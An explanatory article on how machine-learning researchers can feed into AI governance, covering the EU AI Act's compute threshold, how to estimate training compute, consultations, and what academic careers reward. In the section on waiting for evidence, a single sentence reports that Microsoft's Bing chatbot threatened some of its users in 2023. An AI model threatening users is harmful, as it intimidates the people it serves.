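# How machine-learning researchers can contribute to AI governance: part-time, full-time and advisory routes compared

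## Where AI policy needs technical knowledge, and how the routes are compared

AI governance is the making and enforcing of rules for artificial intelligence. Legislatures pass laws, regulators supervise companies, standards bodies publish technical specifications, and AI companies write policies for their own conduct. Much of this work depends on technical judgement, such as deciding what a safety test proves about a model or how to identify a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Few officials can settle such questions alone. Machine-learning researchers, who build and study systems that learn from data, can sometimes settle them, and when they can't, they can usually explain why. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a research agenda, uses the term "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that help people make, check or enforce rules for AI.

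A rule can fail even when people agree on its aim. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a certain performance threshold. *Technical governance*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that within months the chipmaker Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification altered just enough to fall below the threshold.

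### Three stages of a rule

*Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compares policy documents from the EU, the US and China with what researchers could do at the time. It divides the policy cycle into three stages: setting priorities, turning them into concrete requirements, and enforcing those requirements.

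To set priorities, policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems can do, where they fail and how fast they are changing. Central banks get similar information about the economy from their economists before they change interest rates. The UK set up a government institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models and gather evidence on their risks, and the US, Japan and Canada announced similar institutes.

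Setting concrete requirements, such as what a company must report or which systems count as high-risk, takes more detailed technical knowledge. Reuel and colleagues cite as a warning MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the software, and it received a low-risk label that spared it closer scrutiny. The paper also mentions limited resources and industry pressure. Since the agency did employ engineers, the case seems to show a need less for technical staff in general than for people who know the particular technology and have time to examine it.

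Enforcement involves reading what companies hand over, spotting violations and challenging unsound claims. A regulator that can do this also deters violations, because companies expect to be caught. Outside auditors do part of the work, but there were few of them when the paper appeared.

More technical input does not always help. A reader's comment on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a forum post about jobs of this kind, cites a case from arms control in which engineers designing the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty pursued a technical perfection that the parties did not politically need. This delayed the negotiations and let opponents portray the treaty's guarantees as too weak. The account is second-hand but plausible, because researchers judge what is good enough by the standards of research, and a treaty or a law may need less.

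### "State of the art", from statute to inspection

The EU's AI Act shows how much a rule can leave for technical people to fill in. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 55 puts extra duties on providers of the models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. These providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act does not list the tests.

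At the priority-setting stage, the European Parliament and the member states' governments decided which models should carry the duty. They chose a presumption based on computing power, under which a model counts if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A researcher could have contributed evidence at this stage on whether computing power is related to danger at all. In the slides for their paper, Reuel and colleagues treat that as an open question, along with what should count towards the total and whether the threshold should change over time. The question is still relevant because the Act lets the Commission amend the threshold.

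Then somebody has to turn the phrase into tests. The first answer comes from the drafters of a code of practice, a detailed voluntary text that companies can follow to show they meet a legal duty. A later one may come from the committees that write harmonised standards, European technical standards that the Commission requests in support of a law. Reuel and colleagues list some of what these people must work out:

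- how to measure whether an evaluation was thorough;
- how to allow for contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data and a high score may only show memory;
- what access to a model outside testers need;
- how much about the testing a company should disclose.

A researcher can help with the drafting or stay in the laboratory and build the missing tests. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found no evaluations for a wide range of risks, so "the state of the art" for those risks did not include a test. The review also found considerable doubt about whether existing evaluations measured what they were supposed to.

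At the enforcement stage, the company's own staff interpret the phrase first, when they choose which tests to run and write up. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, then has to judge whether those tests were good enough, which requires knowing whether a better one existed at the time. A researcher could work for the company, the Office or an independent evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests models or reviews safety claims. A researcher could also sit on the EU's scientific panel, whose members can issue a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. Because the state of the art moves, tests that satisfied the phrase one year may fail it the next, so everyone involved has to reassess them.

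Standards bodies draw mostly on experts from the industry concerned. Reuel and colleagues see little harm in this when the aim is to make electronic devices work together, because industry and regulators want the same thing. But when a standard determines a developer's legal obligations, and so affects its profits, relying on industry experts invites regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to favour the interests of the industry they govern. Reuel and colleagues therefore want more independent researchers to take part.

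Independent funding helps prevent capture through money, but it may not do much to prevent "cultural capture", in which a regulator comes to think like the industry it regulates. Slides by the same authors raise this problem and note that companies shape much of the research agenda in AI. An academic with no company money may still share a company's idea of what a good test looks like.

### A first list of routes

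Reuel and colleagues sort the opportunities for researchers by whether they take part or all of a working week.

| Commitment | Opportunity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time | Research on technical AI governance | Work on open technical problems; summaries of evidence for wider audiences |
| Part-time | Policy advice | The EU scientific panel; a UN advisory body; sabbaticals; working groups; replies to requests for comment |
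| Part-time | Standards setting | The US agency NIST; the European bodies CEN and CENELEC; the international bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE |
| Full-time | Policy practice | The EU AI Office; US government hiring drives; fellowships such as TechCongress and Horizon |
| Full-time | Think tanks | Turning technical findings into recommendations; tracking AI trends; reviewing existing policies |
| Full-time | "Regulatory entrepreneurship" | Founding organisations that audit or evaluate AI systems |

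The table is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out some routes. The most obvious omission is AI companies, whose internal teams decide what to test and what to tell regulators. 80,000 Hours lists them as a category of employer, along with existing auditors and nonprofits, which a researcher can join without founding anything. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* adds information security, forecasting, grantmaking and "on call" advice to policymakers. Reuel and colleagues' own slides include secondments to the AI Office and research posts at AI safety institutes. A secondment is a temporary posting during which the researcher keeps the original job, so it doesn't fit well in either half of the table.

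A bigger problem is that hours are a poor measure of influence. A member of the EU panel and someone who responds to a consultation both count as part-time advisers, but only the panel member can help trigger an investigation. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* instead distinguishes expertise that an institution employs from expertise it borrows from outside individuals or panels. This distinction matters because, according to *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on designing AI governance institutions, an institution that can't verify technical claims itself may hand significant power over its decisions to others. Outside experts can answer officials' questions, but the institution still needs someone on staff who knows what to ask.

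### How many researchers do this, and whether they want to

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and found that many felt underprepared and poorly informed to make decisions about AI (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*).

Few new PhDs enter government to fill the gap. Reuel and colleagues, citing a 2017 source, put the share of US AI PhD graduates who do so at under 1%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts it at 1.96% for the United States and Canada in 2024, up from a low of 0.7% in 2021. In 2024, 62.75% went into industry and 31.59% into academia. The underlying counts imply that about nine people entered government in 2024 and two in 2021, so a few people's choices can double or halve the share.

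The Computing Research Association (CRA), whose annual Taulbee Survey also supplies the AI figures, has newer data for computing as a whole. Of the 1,515 people who earned US computing doctorates in 2025 and whose jobs the CRA knew, 44 (2.9%) entered government. It had no job information for another 578. University departments, not graduates, complete the survey, and about 73% of US institutions respond on average, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

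None of these numbers measures policy work. A government job may not involve AI policy, and a professor who advises a regulator every month counts under academia. The figures also miss people who enter government later in their careers and people who leave. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump* reported that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and health left federal jobs in 2025. Although those losses span all these fields, a few more AI graduates a year would do little to offset them.

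Recent surveys give only indirect evidence on whether researchers think policy is their business. The largest is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analyses replies that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024, a response rate of 7.6%. Asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 4.0% of those who answered named regulation (too little, too much or badly made), and 5.4% named public misunderstanding of AI. Researchers could help with both problems, but those who worry about bad policy may not be willing to give up a month to improve it.

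O'Donovan and colleagues also review smaller surveys. The Pew Research Center polled 1,013 AI experts and found that they shared the public's wish for more regulation. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing human-level general AI. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 40.9% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked 524 authors from two leading conferences about governance and about which public and private bodies they trusted. These surveys cover what researchers want from policy but don't show how many would work on it.

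Research on scientists in general is slightly more relevant. *Are Productive Scientists More Willing to Engage With the Public?* (2025) reports a survey of 5,208 scientists at 30 US universities. Scientists worry that public engagement takes time from research, yet the more productive ones were slightly more willing to take part in public scholarship. In a Pew survey of roughly 9,000 US adults, reported in AIP's *Public Opinion Divided Over Role of Scientists in Policymaking*, 51% wanted scientists to be active in policy debates about scientific issues and 48% wanted them to stay out.

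Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that policy is the business of the field's largest conference. Governments can set important policy without consulting scientists, so researchers who stay away only lose their say in it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular researcher should speak for the field. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the survey of 4,260, found "diverse and divergent views" among researchers about innovation and responsibility, so an office that consults one researcher hears only one of those views.

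### Four questions for every route

A researcher choosing between a consultation response and a government job needs to compare very unlike things. Four questions apply to both.

1. How much time does it take, and for how long? Ten hours once, two days a month for two years and a permanent post are different commitments even when the subject is the same.
2. What must the researcher give up? Reuel and colleagues name lower public-sector pay and slower progress towards tenure. 80,000 Hours adds weaker job security and the frustration of spending more time writing and talking about technical subjects than building things. Some roles also require a declaration of interests, a signed statement of the jobs, funding, investments and family ties that could bias an adviser, and a researcher may have to drop some of these to take the role.
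3. What power does it carry? An adviser can tell the AI Office that a test is obsolete. A drafter can write the sentence that requires a better one, a committee member can vote on that sentence, and an official can decide that a company has broken it.
4. What shows that it changed an outcome?

Most accounts of policy work are weakest on the last of these, because nobody observes the decision that officials would have made without the expert. Suppose a researcher urges the drafters of a code to require checks for contamination, and the final text requires them. The drafters may have taken the advice, but they may equally have heard the same point from a dozen others or planned the clause all along. Officials also tend to pick advisers whose views they already find sensible, so they may have agreed with the advice before they received it. When an expert talks a ministry out of a bad clause,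 the published law contains no sign of it.

The researcher, the official and whoever paid for the researcher's time are best placed to know what happened, but each has some reason to remember the advice as important. Even careful authors can treat an association as a cause. Bommasani credits the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with "broad changes to international practices" and notes that its reports are closely tied to the Kyoto and Paris agreements. But governments set up the panel, help to choose its experts and negotiate the treaties, so their existing concern about the climate could explain much of both the reports and the agreements.

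Evidence that a route did not work is easier to find than evidence that it did. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments on AI risk and governance. Few people took part, and policymakers did not appear responsive to those who did. An official may still have acted on a comment without saying so, but if a policy text does not change after the comments arrive, the comments probably had little effect on it.

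Evidence that a researcher influenced policy varies in strength. A list of meetings attended or reports published shows only activity. A match between the advice and the final rule is stronger evidence, especially when the advice was specific, unusual and on record before the draft changed. A statement from officials at the time explaining why they changed the text is stronger still. The strongest evidence would be a comparison of similar decisions made with and without technical experts, but governments seldom arrange their work in a way that allows this.

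## Doing research that a regulator can use

Machine-learning researchers can contribute to AI rules without changing jobs by choosing research questions whose answers a rule depends on. They don't need anyone's permission, and the work takes as long as any other research project. But it gives them no formal power, and officials may use the result, misread it or never come across it.

### Questions that rules depend on

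Laws that require safety tests only work if the results are meaningful. One open question is how many times a tester should repeat a test before a regulator relies on the score. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, complain that many AI papers use small samples or don't report the sample size, even though most AI experiments need no human volunteers and researchers could easily run more of them. They also counted the NeurIPS conference papers that mention GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a rough sign that others could rerun the work. The number rose between 2019 and 2024, but many papers still didn't mention it.

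It is unclear how thoroughly outside testers can test a model while the company keeps its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and training data secret. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests building tools that give testers access without exposing private information. Companies also had little legal reason to help. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent risk assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea required them in part.

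Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers also have to secure them. Reuel and colleagues mention watermarks that would show who leaked a model and "self-destructing" models that resist adaptation to harmful uses. Neither was ready for use in 2024, and it is still unclear whether either would stop a determined thief. In the same comparison by Casper and colleagues, only the EU fully required developers to document their security measures.

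Verification means checking whether a developer's statements are true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed existing rules that depend on computing power and found no independent technical way to check the figures companies report. Detecting an undeclared training run is even harder. International agreements would also need verification, because some proposals would ban large training runs outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which specify a limit on total training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

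Somebody also has to turn a law's aims into something measurable. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, and the paper proposes statistical certification as a remedy. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times under those conditions. Whether that rate is acceptable is a political question that depends on what happens when the system fails.

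### How a compute threshold entered the AI Act

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a good example for studying how a technical idea became law, because enough of its history is public.

Regulators want to know which models are dangerous before developers release them. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, gives them a rough early indication. Developers must plan and pay for it in advance, and scaling laws, which describe how models have been observed to improve with more compute, link it to capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using it as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny. But the paper came out after the EU's negotiators had agreed on a compute threshold.

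It is less clear who brought the idea to Brussels. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article written soon after the deal, credits the "Center for AI Governance", apparently the research organisation GovAI, but the footnote cites only a paper on trends in compute, which is weak support. The article also points to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from July 2023 that offered 10²⁶ operations as an example of a simple threshold. The reasoning was that, since nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, regulators should assume that the next generation might be.

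In October 2023 Google (2023) urged negotiators to regulate only high-risk uses of general-purpose models and called compute an unsuitable criterion. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, described the talks as stalled on 1 December. Parliament wanted binding requirements, Spain supported two tiers of rules, and France, Germany and Italy preferred self-regulation. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that compute entered the debate late and that negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) records that the compromise text contained a threshold of 10²⁵ by 7 December. Negotiators reached a political agreement a day later.

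Researchers probably deserve credit for the method, since a specific proposal was on record months before the deal. The case for crediting them with the number is weaker, because it is a tenth of the published suggestion. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission that shares its title with Heim and Koessler's paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) could only infer that the negotiators had "likely" wanted to capture the most advanced models of the time.

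### Estimating a model's training compute

For a large language model, a common approximation is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the model's learned numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

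Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

A second estimate comes from the hardware. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of use on Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of at most 989 trillion operations a second at the relevant precision. If the chips ran at 40% of that peak, they performed about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations in total. The two estimates differ by roughly 16%, which doesn't matter this far above the threshold but could for a model close to it. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both figures, because a large gap between them may reveal a mistake or a false report.

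Whether a model appears to cross the threshold can depend on which parameters are counted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold. An official who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model was over the threshold.

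*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) collects developer-reported figures for both models and estimates by the research group Epoch AI for two OpenAI models.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
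| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Yes | No |

### What researchers found wrong with the threshold, and what changed

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, but researchers disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms get the same capability from less compute, so a regulator who wants to catch every model above a given capability should lower it. Raising it makes sense if the regulator only wants to cover the leading models, because leading developers keep using more compute.

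*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would capture a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. But the table suggests that GPT-5, one of the leading models when it came out, would have fallen below that threshold on Epoch's estimate. The Commission could still have designated it individually, but the threshold exists so that officials don't have to argue every case.

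A count of training operations also excludes the compute a model uses after release to reason at length before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime imposed any obligation on this use. The paper also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to build a leading model below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Erben and colleagues accept that any definition of "cumulative compute" gives developers a reason to design around it.

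The Commission has used some of this research. Its Joint Research Centre convened 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and the European Commission (2025) states that their work informed its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. The guidelines (European Commission, 2025) include an annex on training compute. They set the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at 10²³ operations, ten times the draft figure, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The law firm Slaughter and May describes an indicative test under which a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

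The Commission's acknowledgement is better evidence of influence than most researchers get, but it doesn't show which expert changed which passage. A public consultation also informed the guidelines.

The threshold for systemic risk has not changed, and *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, lists 10²⁵ as in force. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary", which leaves the Commission to judge when that is. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that a review was among the year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had called for one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming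 test* (2026).

### Could NeurIPS produce a consensus?

An official who asks researchers about the compute threshold will get different answers. Bommasani describes three camps: some researchers defend compute thresholds, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and some would combine them with other measures. Sara Hooker, whom Bommasani cites for the case against thresholds, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others.

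Bommasani's proposal for NeurIPS distinguishes three kinds of work. Researchers produce evidence when they run studies whose methods others can check. They synthesise it when they collect and weigh many studies, as the International AI Safety Report does. Experts form a consensus when they generally agree on the basis of accumulated evidence. The field produces plenty of research (NeurIPS received over 25,000 submissions in 2025), but basic facts, such as what people use AI models for, remain scarce. Bommasani knew of no established process for reaching consensus on AI policy. The proposal predates the UN's scientific panel on AI, which may take on part of that work.

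The case for NeurIPS rests on its size and reputation. More than 16,000 people from many branches of the field attended in person in 2024. Bommasani considers the governments' AI summits too political for the job. The proposed pilots are modest: a year-round working group, a track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and debates with surveys of researchers' views before and after the conference. Possible topics include which safety tests to trust and how to design thresholds.

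AI companies help fund NeurIPS and have people in its leadership. Bommasani would manage these links much as the conference manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a conference can't easily hand a whole policy question to people with no ties to its sponsors, the way a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to somebody else.

The more obvious objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brought them together, and that people with opposing views can still agree on better measurement or on how to reduce an uncertainty. The IPCC reaches decisions by discussion rather than by vote, and uses standard terms for degrees of confidence where disagreement remains.

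The compute threshold is a fair test of this reply. Researchers could probably agree on how to count operations for a model like DeepSeek-V3, and perhaps on a forecast of how many models will cross a given threshold, but they are much less likely to agree on where to set it. Erben and colleagues say science alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on what the regulator wants to achieve and how many models it can examine. So a useful consensus is possible, but it would leave out much of what officials most want to know.

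Slowness may be a worse problem than disagreement. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, while Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations just a year earlier. Critics of the IPCC also argue that seeking agreement leads it to play down extreme outcomes, and Bommasani concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

### Whether to wait for evidence

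*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns that if regulators wait for a consensus, companies stay unregulated in the meantime. It mainly criticizes *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which Bommasani and 16 others argued that "highly committal" policies should rest on strong evidence about the risks.

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is lopsided, partly because companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that haven't happened yet. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. To show the resemblance, they print unlabelled quotations about tobacco, climate change and AI and ask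 readers to guess which is which.

That exercise shows that a demand for evidence can serve delay. It gives little evidence of who is using it that way now, since an honest scientist faced with thin evidence would say much the same thing. The paper also makes a more concrete complaint, that five of *A Path*'s 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article didn't list. A note later added to the article says that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

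The most useful part of the argument is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation sets procedures they must follow, such as registering models, documenting risks or reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and defend compute thresholds on the same grounds, since a company wrongly covered by a threshold would only have to do some unnecessary paperwork.

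On this reading, the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because a duty to register a model is hardly "highly committal". They would probably still disagree over costs. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration negligible without measuring it, and an independent risk assessment costs far more than filling in a form. A researcher could help by estimating what each measure would cost and what regulators would learn from it.

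### What an academic career rewards

Machine-learning conferences now accept this kind of work. ICML accepted position papers on AI policy in 2024 and 2025 and hosted a workshop on technical AI governance in 2025. NeurIPS has a position-paper track whose call for papers mentions regulation, and in 2024 it hosted a workshop on "regulatable" machine learning.

Research that is useful to regulators can earn less credit even when there is somewhere to publish it. Bommasani observes that AI researchers give surveys and meta-analyses less prestige than new findings, although policymakers may need them more. The journal TMLR is an exception, as it invites surveys and gives awards for outstanding ones. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that negative results also get less credit. This is a problem for governance because regulators need to know when a popular safety test doesn't measure what people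 think it does.

Governance work probably delays tenure least when the policy question is also a good research question, though Reuel and colleagues don't measure the delay. A better method for detecting undeclared training runs can count as an ordinary technical paper, but a hiring committee may give very little weight to a careful summary for officials.

Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that most computer science academics had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. These ties may make some questions less attractive to ask, though they don't make the results wrong. Reuel and colleagues suggest that governments fund national interdisciplinary programmes and give legal protection to researchers who audit AI systems.

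## Answering consultations, testifying and signing public letters

A researcher with a useful result doesn't have to wait for officials to find it. Governments regularly hold consultations, in which they request written comments on a proposal or question. Anyone can reply, and a reply takes a few hours or days. Hearings, court briefs and open letters are similarly short commitments. How much a comment can change depends a good deal on whether anyone is legally required to answer it.

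### What a US agency must do with a comment

When a US agency wants to make a binding rule, it normally publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs the process, sets no minimum comment period. *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) gives 30 to 60 days as the usual range, with 180 or more for some complex rules. An executive order recommends at least 60 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Agencies can generally ignore late comments.

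*What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) processes comments. Staff or contractors group form letters, then split long comments into parts and match each part with the section of the rule it would change. The specialist responsible for that section decides how to respond. Contractors may know the rule less well than staff, so an unlabelled paragraph can end up with the wrong specialist. Staff disregard vague comments, and they can respond to an unsupported opinion by simply stating that they disagree.

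Agencies must respond to "significant" comments, because courts have interpreted the Act as requiring it. "Significant" has no authoritative definition, but the EPA largely applies the word to comments that are on topic and offer new data or specific, reasoned arguments. An agency has to justify its final rule from the record, which includes the comments, data and expert opinions it has gathered, and not by the number of comments on each side. A court may strike down a rule if the agency failed to consider a comment properly, so agency lawyers look for comments that read like preparation for a lawsuit.

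*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) points out that studies commenters place in the public record can later serve as a basis for a court challenge. A professor working alone is unlikely to sue, but an organisation with lawyers may use the studies.

A request for information creates no such duty. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) gave the public from 6 February to 15 March to send up to 15 pages. The government promised only to take comments "into consideration" and reserved the right to reuse their text without attribution. A researcher whose comment went unread would have no rule to challenge.

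One advantage of requests for information is that they come early, before officials have committed to a text. The same is true of an "advance notice", which an agency can publish before it drafts a rule. *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development* (Naughton, Schmid and colleagues) argues that commenters help set the agenda at this stage, and tests the idea on 36 transport rules and almost 500 comments. A reply can also reach more than one office. NITRD (2025), which coordinates federal computing research, announced that it would consider the Action Plan responses when updating the national AI research strategy.

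### What the European Commission must do

The EU process has more stages. Under the European Commission (2023) toolbox for its staff, a "call for evidence" on an early plan runs for four weeks and a full public consultation for twelve. According to a guide by the health organisation EPHA (2025), the Commission usually takes free-text feedback for another four weeks when it later drafts the secondary rules that fill in a law, and it must report how it took that feedback into account. Machine-learning researchers have reason to watch for this last stage, because the Commission would use a delegated act, which is a secondary rule of this kind, to change the AI Act's compute threshold.

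The Commission must publish a factual summary within eight weeks after a public consultation, according to an opinion piece in Euronews (2026). A researcher learns less from a summary than from a reply, because the Commission can record a point respondents raised without explaining why it rejected it. For targeted consultations, which go to selected groups, publishing a summary is only "good practice".

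The Commission may also hold fewer consultations. In April 2026 it proposed to define when "urgency" justifies skipping them, according to *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026), a critical response from the environmental group EEB. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) warns that duties to consult under the EU treaties could become discretionary. The Commission counted 100 business associations, 65 NGOs and 29 citizens among the respondents to the call for evidence on the reform.

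### Who answers questions about AI

*Lost in Translation*, the comparison of three national consultations, also counts who replied. Australia consulted on responsible AI, the US on AI models with openly available weights, and Colombia on a roadmap for ethical AI.

| Consultation | Responses counted | Universities and research bodies | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 447 | 66 (15%) | 106 (24%) | 161 (36%) |
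| United States, 2024 | 326 | 25 (8%) | 30 (9%) | 241 (74%) |
| Colombia, 2024 | 73 | 42 (58%) | 18 (25%) | 1 (1%) |

The categories don't match exactly across countries. *Lost in Translation* groups think tanks with universities for Australia and the US, while Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in. A professor replying privately could therefore count as academia in Colombia and as an individual elsewhere. Still, 25 submissions from all US universities and think tanks is a small number for a question as technical as the release of model weights.

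The Action Plan request drew far more replies. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think-tank analysis, counts 10,068, of which 9,313 (93%) came from individuals. Companies, universities, nonprofits and other organisations sent the remaining 755 (7.5%). About 95% of the individual submissions concerned copyright.

IFP judged that over 90% of the individual submissions were extremely short and had no policy substance. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model instructed to discard comments without meaningful policy input, and it discarded only 485. Both analyses used AI to process the same files, so whether a comment counts as "substantive" depends heavily on the instructions given to the AI. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, which is another reason for researchers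 to put their main request in the first paragraph.

The organisations also asked for different things. Academic bodies concentrated on basic science and infrastructure. The leading AI developers tended to avoid the topic of evidence of risks. Of the 4,784 recommendations IFP extracted, 605 were on that topic, including calls for standard risk tests, outside audits and funding for research on how models work internally.

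IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the organisations' comments with the White House's July 2025 plan. The plan included three popular requests, which concerned training in AI skills, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. It contained almost nothing on copyright, privacy legislation or safeguards for high-risk uses, which were also among the most common requests. It gave high priority to a campaign against "woke AI" that few organisations had asked for. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used statistical analysis of topics and found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns.

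That overlap is weak evidence that companies persuaded anyone. The government had announced before receiving any comments that the plan would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation, so companies that asked for light regulation were asking for what the government already intended. The plan's omission of copyright is more informative, because it shows that thousands of comments weren't enough to get a subject included.

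### Whether comments change binding rules

Studies of formal rule-making are more encouraging. *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* examined 1,444 comments from interest groups on 40 federal rules and concluded that the groups could often change the rules' content.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. It used language models to divide comments into claims, link the claims to provisions and check whether the agency took them up in the final text. Among comments linked to a provision that the agency had modified, the agency took wording directly from 11% and addressed the substance of another 12% in its own words. For newly added provisions, the shares were 26% and 32%. Human reviewers checked a sample of the cases labelled as direct borrowing and upheld 80%.

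These percentages leave out comments on provisions that the agency didn't change. In the dockets where Spangher and colleagues could compare a proposal with its final rule, agencies kept 49% of the proposed provisions as they were, dropped 43% and modified 8%. The researchers could link about 18% of all comments to any agency response. Raw totals are also a poor measure of how much useful advice agencies receive, since the Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of the comments, many of them from mass campaigns.

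The median provision that received any comments received only two, which is more encouraging for specialists. A researcher who comments on an obscure technical clause may be one of very few people offering evidence.

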